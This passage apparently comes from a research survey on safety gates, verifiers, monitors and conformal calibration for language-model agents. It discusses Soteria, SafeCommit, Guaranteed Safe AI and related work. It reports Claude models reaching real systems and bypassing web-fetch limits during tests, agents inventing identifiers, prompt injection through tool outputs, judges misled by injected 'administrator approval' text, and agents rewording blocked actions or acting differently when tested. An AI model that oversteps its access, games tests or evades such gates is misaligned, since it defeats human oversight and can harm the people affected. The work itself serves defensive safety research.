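The monitor blocks calls using the same rules that the evaluation uses to count violations, so the absence of violations is partly built in. While auditing the results, the researchers corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. In a new deployment, the agent might act before anyone noticed such errors.

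The monitor is essential to this result. Without it, agents with verified plans still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks with one model and 22 with another. Some plans had not passed every check, and the agents did not always follow those that had.

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without protection and eight with Soteria, but eight of the 13 unprotected successes broke a rule. Soteria cost about two and a half times as much per airline task, because it made a new plan at each turn of the conversation, but less than half as much per Toolathlon task.

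### When blocking costs completed tasks

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the gate. They tested two small open models on 50 airline and 115 shop tasks. Each model worked alone, with a verifier that applied general checks, or with a verifier that also had the domain's safety rules. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier was the same model in a different role. If it rejected three attempts in a row, the third went through anyway.

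In the best case, the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden calls. But with the verifier, agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks without a violation in any setting, compared with at most 2.6% when they had no verifier. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Many violations involved invented identifiers. In one run, a user hesitated to give personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode, and the shop's system accepted them. The larger model invented identifiers in about 94% of its runs on shop tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the high interception rate. Only 28 runs included an attempt that went through after three rejections, so the verifier probably failed to flag most of the invented identifiers.

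A verifier that only reads text cannot easily determine where a customer number came from. Sah and colleagues propose that a program compare each identifier with earlier tool results. Soteria has rules of this kind, such as one requiring the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same booking.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four short programs as gates for an airline agent. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbade it. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message. One gate read the booking and blocked cancellations that the policy did not allow. The other three covered baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records the agent had not read.

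With gpt-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and the improvement was almost the same in a replication with 750 runs. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which fired 161 times and was right every time. The baggage gate was right in only two of 42 cases. So even a simple programmed rule can be wrong, and it then makes the same mistake every time.

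The gates helped because they prevented damage that would have ruined the task. They brought no improvement on shop tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden requests. If a gate crashed, it let the action through by design. This avoids false blocks, but hard safety would require blocking the action instead.

The table counts all completed tasks, including those in which the agent broke a rule:

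| Study | Agent and tasks | Completed without the check | Completed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Small model, mixed tasks, stricter gate | 25.4% | 18.0% |
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, airline, verifier with safety rules | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, airline, verifier with safety rules | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
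| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 18.6% |

Ray's stricter gate blocked 78% of tool calls and reduced successful attacks, in which instructions hidden in the agent's data misled it, from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and barely reduced the number of completed tasks, but 30 attacks still succeeded.

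Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Ray compared 389 matched pairs of runs and found that 5 attacks succeeded only with the stricter gate and 22 only with the lighter one. An engineer therefore cannot work out a gate's effect from recordings of an agent running without one.

Whether a check reduces the number of completed tasks depends largely on what happens after it blocks an action. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent repeatedly ran into the same gate and failed all five attempts. Soteria's plans give the agent another route, which probably explains part of Soteria's advantage. Its planner could also reuse a library of verified procedures that the competing methods did not have, which may explain another part.

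### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar structure for AI systems in general. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

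The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing. The designer may use several world models or a probability distribution over them. Together, the models must include every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, allow for more outcomes than can really occur. Soteria is a small-scale example that uses contracts as the world model, policy rules as the specification and an automated verifier.

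Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on later inputs resembling the test inputs, and a system might behave well only when it recognises a test. They cite bridge building as a precedent for using theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

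The world model is the weak point of the proposal, because it has to supply what live systems lack. A proof about an email assistant doesn't cover harm through an effect that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modeling the world conservatively. If the designer doesn't know whether a supplier charges a cancellation fee, the model can allow for both possibilities. This works for a fee, but if the model allows the recipient of an email to do anything, the verifier cannot approve any email, just as nothing can be certified when the error bound ε is too wide.

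The specification can also be wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and identified specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. If a rule is mistranslated, a verifier can produce a valid proof that the agent obeys it, even though the agent may break the intended rule. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that adequate specifications are hard to write and suggest using several at once, or a probability distribution over them. That helps if at least one captures the intended meaning and has enough influence on the result.

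Defenders of written world models can fairly reply that testing also depends on assumptions, and that other people can at least inspect a written model. This argument is good when the environment is a booking system with a few dozen tools, because an engineer can compare the tools' contracts with the code. It is much weaker when the agent has open access to the web, where most of the relevant code belongs to others.

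### When the engineered structure is false

Suppose the contract for cancelling a flight lists one effect, that the booking's status becomes "cancelled", but the real tool also cancels a linked hotel room. The plan passes verification, the monitor allows the call, and the result matches the contract, yet the traveller loses the room. Soteria's plan verification assumes accurate contracts, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Soteria stops if a result contradicts a postcondition, a safeguard that SafeOpt's published pseudocode lacks. But this check covers only what the contract mentions, so it cannot detect the hotel cancellation. A robot model that leaves out velocity has the same problem.

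Permissions can change after the engineer has set up the gate. If a gate updates its list of approved recipients every hour and the user removes someone at 10:05, an email to that person at 10:30 still passes. The rule and the gate's program are both correct, but the list is out of date. Reading the user's current list right before each action shortens the delay between a change and its enforcement. Where that is impossible, the engineer can make permissions expire unless someone renews them, much as TVSafeOpt's certificates do.

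An environment can also be less isolated than its users believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

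In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also sees failures in the models. They may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

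Anthropic added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs continuously. Prompts should now contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails and the model can reach the internet.

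Extra safeguards help most if they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together only 0.01% of the time, a calculation Dalrymple and colleagues also use. But if both rely on the same network settings, one mistake in those settings can disable them together.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data behind an access restriction, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*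 (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A tool for fetching pages belongs in a safe seed set only if its limits hold against an agent that is trying to finish a task, even though fetching a page seems to be only reading. Unlike a drone, a language agent may search out gaps in its designer's model, because a route that the engineer overlooked can also be a way to complete the task. In its August guidance, Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a permitted solution, because agents often look for other ways when a task is impossible.

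Cutting off live access makes the environment's assumed structure true by construction again, provided that someone checks the isolation. However, these evaluations can then no longer test how Claude behaves on live websites.

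## Learned similarity and calibration for language agents

An agent that works on live websites or in other people's systems can't rely only on structure that its owner has built, so its safety guarantee depends partly on patterns in data. Past tasks may show how to handle similar ones, past cases may indicate which situations the agent could be in, and test results may show how often a safety check fails. Each of these uses requires an assumption about how past data relates to the agent's next action.

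### Smoothness across tasks

SafeOpt can certify an untried setting because it assumes that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. The comparable assumption for a language agent is that similar tasks call for similar behaviour. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this assumption is less reliable when the agent must also be safe.

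Their theorem concerns a linear system whose next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero. For every task there is a best controller K(Q), which turns the state into an action. The ordinary controller maximises expected reward, while the safe one maximises reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constants of the two maps from task to controller satisfy

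Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_ordinary), with c = a³ / [ ‖A‖·(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ].

‖A‖ measures how strongly the current state carries over to the next one, and ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect it. R sets the penalty on actions, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R align. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and a = 0.9, c is about 4.9 when ‖A‖ = 0.05, so neighbouring tasks can need safe controllers that differ far more than the ordinary ones do. c grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero. When ‖A‖ = 0.3, c is only 0.81, and the theorem no longer implies that the map from tasks to safe controllers is steeper than the map to ordinary ones.

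In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe map, even when the theorem's conditions failed. Slutzky and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the controller from the task, using 64,000 training tasks in ten dimensions. On the training tasks, the network's squared error was 0.012% of the squared size of the correct answer for safe controllers and 0.132% for ordinary ones. On new tasks, it was 12.66% for safe controllers and 0.14% for ordinary ones.

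Two further experiments used more realistic agents. In the first, a network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter by imitating one of three teachers. One ignored safety, another avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and a third prepared for gusts of up to 20% of the drone's weight. In the second, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, learned to fill in customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe version of this teacher followed seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning about an invalid phone number. The student saw the teacher's actions but not the rules.

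| Student's task | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48% | 25.94% |

The quadcopter errors use the same scale as before. The percentages are the share of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

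Safety can make the task harder to generalise. For example, the direct routes to two neighbouring targets may be almost the same, while the safe routes pass on opposite sides of a forbidden cube. A student that has learned one safe route can't get the other by changing it slightly.

The linear theorem does not cover language models. It relies on a natural distance between tasks, which written requests lack, and it covers disturbances but not forbidden states. It also uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of learning. The customer-records experiment is more direct evidence, but it used one small model and 30 task templates, only six of them for testing. It also measured mismatches with the teacher rather than violations, so a warning worded slightly differently from the teacher's would count as an error, and only the safe teacher had to write such warnings. The result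 is still a good reason not to infer safety on new tasks from safety on old ones, even if the agent completes the new tasks competently.

### The same request with different effects

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete temporary files and send a completion note. Its memory records that the folder /work/run/latest is disposable, but someone may since have replaced the folder with a link to shared results. The request, the path and the delete command would be the same as last week, but the command could now destroy other people's work.

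If the agent measures similarity by text, the two cases are at distance zero but differ completely in safety, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough. The weaker condition of local generalization, which Plaut and colleagues use for mentors, also fails, because last week's approval doesn't apply to the new case. The agent needs to check the missing fact, such as whether the path is a link, and include it in its description of the situation.

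The source of an instruction can matter as much as what a path points to. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, but in one case of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance (50%). When the judges also saw the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion scored 56.1% and one with half a billion stayed at 50%, so showing a judge the source doesn't guarantee that it will use it.

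Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning descriptions of tasks in which the relationship between a task and its safe execution is simpler. Such a description would have to distinguish the real folder from the link. A model can learn this distinction from data only if the data include examples where it mattered.

### Acting only if every retained situation is safe

SafeCommit, the method by Akewar and Ranjan, replaces smoothness with a list of possible situations. In their example, the folder may still be temporary, it may have become a link to shared results, or the recipient's address in the agent's memory may be outdated or forged. Before an action with side effects, the method works as follows:

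1. It lists situations that would affect whether the action is safe, and removes any that contradict firm evidence.
2. It gives each remaining situation a score for how badly it fits the evidence, such as the age and source of a memory.
3. It retains every situation whose score is at or below a threshold.
4. It allows the action only if the action is safe in all the retained situations.
5. If no action passes, it looks for a cheap and harmless check that could rule out the situations standing in the way. If no check is worthwhile, it postpones the action, asks a person or gives up.

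In the example, the possible link blocks deletion, and the doubtful address blocks sending. Looking up the recipient could clear the note for sending, but deletion would remain blocked. The list doesn't have to describe the whole computer, because the method can merge any two situations in which the same actions are safe.

The threshold comes from earlier cases in which the true situation is known. With 2,000 such cases and a target α of 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest of the true situations' scores. If the new case resembles the earlier ones in a sense explained below, its true situation scores above the threshold with probability at most α.

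The risk bound follows from asking how an unsafe action could pass. If the true situation is among the retained ones, the action is safe in it. An unsafe action can therefore pass only if the true situation is missing, either because the method never listed it or because it listed the situation and then dropped it. Let β be the probability that the true situation was never listed. Then

P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)·α ≤ α + β.

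With α = 5% and β = 10%, the risk is at most 14.5%, or 15% under the simpler bound. The derivation also assumes that the designer has correctly specified which actions are safe in each situation.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator where each case had three to six possible situations and three actions. The agent's memory was outdated, contradictory or deliberately falsified, or it contained permissions that no longer applied. The list of possible situations always included the true one, so β was zero. They used an α of 5%.

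| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the situation that fits best | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Check one retained situation at random, then act on the best fit | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

A single random check provides most of the reduction in unsafe actions. SafeCommit roughly halves the number of unsafe actions that remain, because it chooses checks relevant to the proposed action. Without checks, SafeCommit is just as safe, but it takes no action in more than half of cases. The simulated checks always gave the right answer, but a real permission lookup may not.

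### When the true situation is not on the list

In a second experiment, the simulator left the true situation off the list about 10% of the time. Unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, within the bound of 15.1%. The method never postponed an action or asked for help in these runs. When the true situation was missing, checks could only distinguish between incorrect situations, and a harmful action could be safe in all of them.

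The omission probability β therefore has the same role as the missing grain of truth in a Bayesian prior. More calibration can lower α but not β, because no threshold can retain a situation that nobody proposed. A designer could add a catch-all situation, "something else is true", in which every irreversible action is unsafe. SafeCommit would then block every irreversible action until a check ruled out the catch-all, and no ordinary check can do that.

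An engineer can estimate β by auditing past cases to check whether the list contained the truth. If the engineer audits 300 random cases and finds no omissions, they can be 95% confident that β was below about 1% for cases of that kind. The engineer must be able to find the truth without relying on the list, and the audits provide little evidence about β for a new tool or a new kind of attack.

### Calibrating a gate on past cases

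SafeCommit sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the errors a method made on known cases to set a safety margin. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) extends this to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the method becomes more cautious. *CARE* (2026) applies conformal risk control to medical summaries.

Suppose a language model rates how dangerous each proposed action is, and a gate blocks actions above some rating. The engineer has n recorded violations. Let m be the number of them that the gate would let through at a given strictness. The engineer chooses the least strict setting for which

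(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 recorded violations and α = 5%, the gate may miss at most nine of them. This guarantees that it will miss the next violation with probability at most 5%. The proof needs no assumption about how the language model produces its ratings.

The 5% bound requires exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new case with any recorded one would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the new violation is equally likely to be any of the 200. The extra 1 in the formula counts it as a miss in advance, so at most ten of the 200 are missed at the chosen setting. The probability that the new violation is one of them is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%.

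The formula also sets a minimum number of violations that an engineer must collect. Even if the gate catches every recorded violation, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a 5% target needs at least 19 violations and a 0.1% target at least 999. Ray calibrated 23 judges on halves of a set with only 35 violations, so each calibration used 17 or 18. That is too few for a 5% target, and the only valid setting for every judge was to block everything. At a 10% target, one of the better judges missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

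The guarantee is an average over violations, so a gate that misses 5% of them overall could still miss most attempts to change a payment's recipient if such attempts are rare in the data. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports better results from setting a separate threshold for each field of a tool call. When calibrated on three sets of tools and tested on a fourth, this version stayed within a 2% risk limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, while a single overall threshold did so in only 12. This suggests that calibration can carry over to new tools, at least when the attacks remain similar.

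### Changes that break exchangeability

The detector in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* checked for overlap between a tool call and the attacker's text. Its old threshold failed once the attacks no longer contained that exact text, with the violation rate averaging 4.8% and reaching 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the rate to at most 0.06%, but this requires collecting examples of them first.

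An attacker can also target the judge directly. Ray added 16 tokens about an administrator's prior approval to the text the judges saw. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η per action, the guaranteed upper limit on risk over H actions rises from δ to δ + Hη. With η = 0.2, this limit guarantees nothing after five actions. An engineer who knows a small enough upper limit on η can make the gate stricter to compensate, but experiments with particular attacks give only a lower limit.

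Exchangeability can fail without an attacker or a new task. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran the trained models, varying the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight models and 12 configurations, they found that testing with the same settings used for calibration can substantially overstate how often the guarantee holds once those settings change. The size of the effect varied between models and data sets. A company that switches to a cheaper configuration should therefore recalibrate, even if it keeps the same model.

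### When blocking changes the next proposal

A gate can also invalidate its own calibration by changing how the agent behaves. After a block, an agent may give up, ask the user, or try to reach the same goal another way, and recordings made without a gate contain none of these reactions.

Ray proves that no number of such recordings can determine how well a gate will work. The proof uses two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges make the same errors. When a gate blocks the first action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Any estimate based only on the recordings and the judge's scores must be the same for both systems, so it is wrong for at least one.

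Suppose a gate misses 5% of violations, and an agent attempts one violation per run. If the agent stops when it is blocked, the risk of a violation is 5% per run. If it instead rewords the action and tries again, up to a total of 20 attempts, the risk is 64%, assuming the gate's errors are independent. The two agents look the same in recordings made without a gate, because the first attempt always succeeds and neither agent has to retry. The retries may also be harder to detect than the recorded violations, since the agent has learned which wording the gate blocks.

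Ray's conformal guarantee therefore applies only if the violations proposed with the gate running are exchangeable with those used for calibration. An engineer can collect new data with the gate in place, but changing the gate may change the agent's behaviour again. If the engineer knew exactly how the agent reacts to blocks, a standard optimisation could find the gate with the fewest unnecessary interventions for a given risk, but nobody has such an exact model of a language agent on a live system. In a small two-step model, a gate that remembered the whole history met a 5% risk limit with an average penalty of 0.551 for unnecessary interventions, compared with 0.863 for a gate that used only the current score and step number.

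### Calibration for a new policy

If the agent causes the change by adopting a new policy, its owner may know enough to correct for it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and its recorded outcomes, then calculates how far a new policy may depart from the safe one. If the new policy is five times as likely as the safe one to take some action, each recorded outcome of that action counts five times in the risk estimate.

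Their method limits how much more likely an action may become under the new policy than under the old one. It starts with a strict limit and loosens it while the estimated risk, plus a safety allowance, stays within the user's target. The agent then draws actions from the policies and rejects some at random to stay within the limit. Unlike the method in the section on kernels, which adjusts to violations as they occur, this one has a guarantee from the first deployment.

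Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, on choosing which data to label, and on designing biological molecules. In the design task, moderate risk limits sometimes improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.

The guarantee limits the average rate of violations but doesn't rule them out. It requires that the environment stay the same, that the original policy be safe, and that the agent know the probability each policy assigns to an action. An action that the original policy never takes has no recorded outcomes to reweight, so the method can't approve it. Like SafeOpt, the method must start from what is already known to be safe. It also can't correct for a supplier that changes its rules or an attacker who adapts to the new policy.

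### From tests to deployment

Calibration data often come from tests, so exchangeability also requires the agent to behave in tests as it does in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real situations at OpenAI. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

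For these models, a gate calibrated on tests might be stricter than necessary. But it could be too lenient for another model, or for one that guesses a test's purpose correctly. Hsu and Arnesen note that models often recognise a test and occasionally change their behaviour in response, which weakens any inference from tests to deployment. Monitoring agents in use could reveal some of the difference between their behaviour in tests and in deployment, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

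A single test run can also miss actions that an agent takes only rarely. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) search through the possible runs, looking especially for unlikely, harmful ones. They first selected requests that four models had all handled safely in a single run with the randomness switched off. On these requests, the best model had an average safety score of only 0.88, where 1 means that the search found no unsafe run. Because the search favours dangerous runs, this score doesn't mean that 12% of ordinary runs would be unsafe.

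### How small risks add up

A fairly good gate can still leave a high risk of failure over many actions. If 2% of proposed actions are violations and the gate misses 5% of those, the risk of harm per action is 0.1%. If the risk is independent across actions, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is about 63%.

A language agent's failures are often not independent, since one false belief can affect many actions. The average rate of harmful actions therefore doesn't determine the risk that a run contains at least one. If the average is 0.1% and each run has 1,000 actions, that risk could be as low as 0.1%, if one run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the others never do, or as high as 100%, if every run contains exactly one harmful action.

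SafeCommit's bound also applies to one decision at a time. At the simulator's rate of 2.6%, 20 independent decisions would include at least one unsafe action about 41% of the time. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, or checking again after every action that changes something.

Dividing the risk budget among the actions works without independence but needs a lot of data. Ray's theorem requires a miss rate of at most 0.001% to limit the risk of a 1,000-action run to 1%. By the calibration formula, the engineer would need at least 99,999 recorded violations to show this, even if the gate caught them all.

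Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division. An engineer who counts each run as safe or unsafe can reach a 1% target with as few as 99 recorded runs, if the gate keeps all of them safe. This guarantee requires that a stricter gate never turns a safe run into an unsafe one. Ray's paired runs violate that condition, because five attacks succeeded only with the stricter gate. Prinster and colleagues prove a version without this condition, but it requires that replacing one calibration case has little effect on the result.

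*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs, from the user's request through searches and tool calls to the final answer. The runs must still be exchangeable with future ones, and according to the paper, old runs may no longer describe the agent once its search system, tools or users change.
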